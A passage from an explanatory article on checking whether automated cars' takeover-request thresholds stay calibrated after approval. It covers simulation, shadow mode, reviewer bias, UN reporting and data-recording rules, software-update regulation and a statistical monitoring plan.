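One remedy is to reconstruct the scene in simulation and let the software keep driving. Engineers can do this for thousands of takeovers and repeat each one with small variations. But the simulated traffic has to react to a car that behaves differently from the real one, and those reactions are guesses. Simulated sensor data may also be cleaner than the original, as *S2R-Bench* found for cameras in fog. If no sensor detected a lorry, the reconstruction may omit it too. Overly clean data and missing objects would usually make the system look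 safer than it is.

The manufacturer can also run the system in the background while a person drives. The software plans a path and estimates its risk without controlling the car, and engineers compare the plan with what the driver did. This tests the system on real roads with real sensors, but the driver keeps correcting the car's position, so small errors don't accumulate as they would if the system were in control. The system's plan can also differ from the driver's actions without being wrong. In addition, people tend to drive manually on different roads and in different weather than when they use the automation.

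Human reviewers can judge recordings that a simulator handles badly, such as one of a police officer waving traffic through. However, they may be influenced by knowing that the driver took over. Mixing in recordings without a takeover, and not telling reviewers which are which, would at least expose some of this bias. Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If 1 in 1,000 windows near the threshold is a real failure and reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones as failures, 1,000 windows will yield about 10 false failures and 1 real one.

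Randomly withholding some takeover requests would give a more reliable answer, but a manufacturer could not responsibly do this to customers on a motorway. It could do so on a test track, with a professional driver ready to intervene and dummy vehicles as obstacles. The known outcomes would show how often simulation and reviewers get similar cases wrong.

### What the UN rules require after approval

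GTR 26 and Regulation 185 require manufacturers to monitor their systems on the road. According to Sidley, the draft GTR also requires them to investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and to use what they learn to refine the hazards they have identified. These duties are part of a safety management system, a set of company processes that undergo regular internal and external audits.

Under the draft, as Consumer Reports (2026) describes it, manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report broader trends periodically. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objects that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. It also notes that minor sensor damage could make a car undrivable, and that towing it away could then trigger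 a report.

Both triggers concern harm that has already happened, which is the greater difficulty for calibration. If the car drifts towards a lorry without issuing a request and the fallback user grabs the wheel in time, the event may meet neither trigger. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed adding leading indicators, which count warning signs such as near misses, and measurable criteria for each class of occurrence. The amendments would also explicitly link findings to corrective action and a review of the approval.

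The Commission tested such indicators on SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The result supports using near misses as early evidence, though automated cars may have different kinds of near misses from human drivers.

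#### What the car must record

The new rules also require a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs summarises recommendations for it, which include time-stamped records of when a feature switches on or off, when the car leaves its ODD and when it carries out a fallback response. The car would also store a time series of its motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. Sidley adds that authorities must be able to retrieve the data in a standard format and get the manufacturer's help in interpreting them.

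A proposed amendment from May 2026 would require images to be recorded from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car issued a takeover request 10 seconds before a collision, the images would start 3 seconds too late to show the scene that prompted it. For a forecast made 20 seconds before the collision, they would start 13 seconds too late.

The United Kingdom has asked what a manufacturer must report and what the car must record after the car reaches a mitigated risk condition, including when the fallback user has failed to take over. The answer will affect whether engineers can learn from unanswered takeover requests.

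Reports could also miss shift caused by repairs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance would change the examples of maintenance issues, dropping hardware that fails its safety specification and adding failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions. A new windscreen that bends light slightly differently would match neither example if it met its specification and was fitted correctly.

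#### Keeping the safety case up to date

Consumer Reports sees combining a safety management system with a safety case for each feature as a way to keep safety claims valid when software or operating conditions change. If the case relies on a calibrated estimate, evidence that the estimate has drifted should therefore prompt a revision. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance document explains reporting templates and thresholds but creates no new obligations. It also reports that drafters were still working in 2026 on examples and metrics for operation outside the ODD, and on turning events from the road into new test scenarios.

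### Software updates and the Dutch proposal

Recalibrating or retraining a system changes its software, so UN Regulation 156 on software updates applies. A UN text on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update. The text also rules out incremental training in the field for regulated safety systems. This seems to exclude a driving model that adapts its own network on the road. Adaptive conformal inference is less clear because it moves a limit without retraining anything, and a manufacturer would be wise to have the method and its permitted range assessed before release.

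In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed adding an AI management system to the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring in operation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would regulate how a company manages its AI, so product-specific AI tests and a new approval for every model update would be unnecessary.

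This could let a manufacturer correct a winter calibration error before the winter was over. It would also make the company's own checks more important, since an update could change the real risk at the threshold without an outside assessor examining it. Requiring every new version to meet approved calibration limits would be a good compromise. The summary of the proposal doesn't mention such limits, and the UN group on AI's own reference document isn't due until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

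End-to-end systems may also make it harder to find the cause of an error. Japan has asked regulators to consider these systems separately because their decisions are difficult to trace and reproduce. If a system fails to request a takeover, engineers might be unable to tell whether it misread the scene, chose a bad path or underestimated the risk of a reasonable one.

### Whether the required data would reveal a bad threshold

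The required data would probably reveal a severe error eventually, but not a moderate one. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive themselves for 200 hours a year, and reportable collisions without a takeover request occur once per million hours. The manufacturer would expect two such collisions a year, or four if a shift doubled the rate. But even at the original rate, four or more would occur by chance in about one year out of seven. A tenfold increase would be obvious by the end of a year, but about 20 collisions would have happened by then.

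Consumer Reports wants reports to state whether the system issued a request to intervene and how far cars have travelled with the automation engaged, because crash counts alone can't show how safe a system is. With those additions, an authority could compare collision rates between countries or software versions, but to check calibration it would also need the failure estimates and the outcomes of ordinary windows with the same estimates. The published summaries of the recording rules list neither, so an authority would have to request them through the safety case or press for an amendment. Under the proposed timetable reported by GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2028.

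### A monitoring plan

A manufacturer can log the missing data itself. For each 20-second window of automated driving, the car should store the failure probability, the threshold, the software version, its ODD readings, the condition of its sensors, and any request, takeover or hard braking that followed. At 200 hours a year, each car would produce 36,000 short records. Full sensor recordings take far more space, so the car could keep them only for requests, unprompted takeovers, emergency manoeuvres and a random one in 1,000 of the other windows. The random sample would show what uneventful windows look like, and 10,000 cars would supply about 360,000 such recordings a year.

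The log should record whether the driver was available, but it doesn't need video of their face. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that U.S. state biometric privacy laws could affect the storage of gaze data.

Simulation can give each sampled window a provisional label. Reviewers would then check the apparent failures and a random selection of the rest. Engineers must include unprompted takeovers, because leaving them out could hide half the failures, as in the example above. They must also give each randomly sampled window 1,000 times the weight of a recording the car always keeps.

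They can then group the windows by software version, country, season, weather, light, and sensor age or replacement. Within each group, they should look separately at scores just below the threshold. The table uses the earlier target that windows scoring just below 0.11% should fail at most 0.15% of the time.

| Result in a group | Action |
|---|---|
| The inputs or the alarm rate have changed, but there are no new labels | Label that group first, and reduce speed in scenes unlike the validation data |
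| Fewer than 2,000 independent labelled windows just below the threshold | Collect more, since even no failures would not show that the rate is below 0.15% |
| The whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.15% | Reduce speed or suspend the feature in those conditions, and test a fresh sample |
| The fresh sample confirms the result | Recalibrate if the scores still rank the risks correctly, otherwise retrain, and revise the safety case |
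| The car comes close to a collision without issuing a request | Investigate immediately, whatever the group's average |

With 80 failures in 40,000 equally weighted windows, the rate would be 0.20% and the interval about 0.16% to 0.25%, so the manufacturer should act. With 66 failures, the interval would be about 0.13% to 0.21%, and the manufacturer would need more data. The fresh sample guards against false alarms, because an engineer who checks 100 groups could expect two or three to exceed the limit by chance even if all were exactly on target.

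Before releasing a correction, engineers can run the new software on the stored recordings and compare its scores with the existing labels. They should include some recordings that were not used to fit the software, and relabel any scene in which the new version would drive differently.
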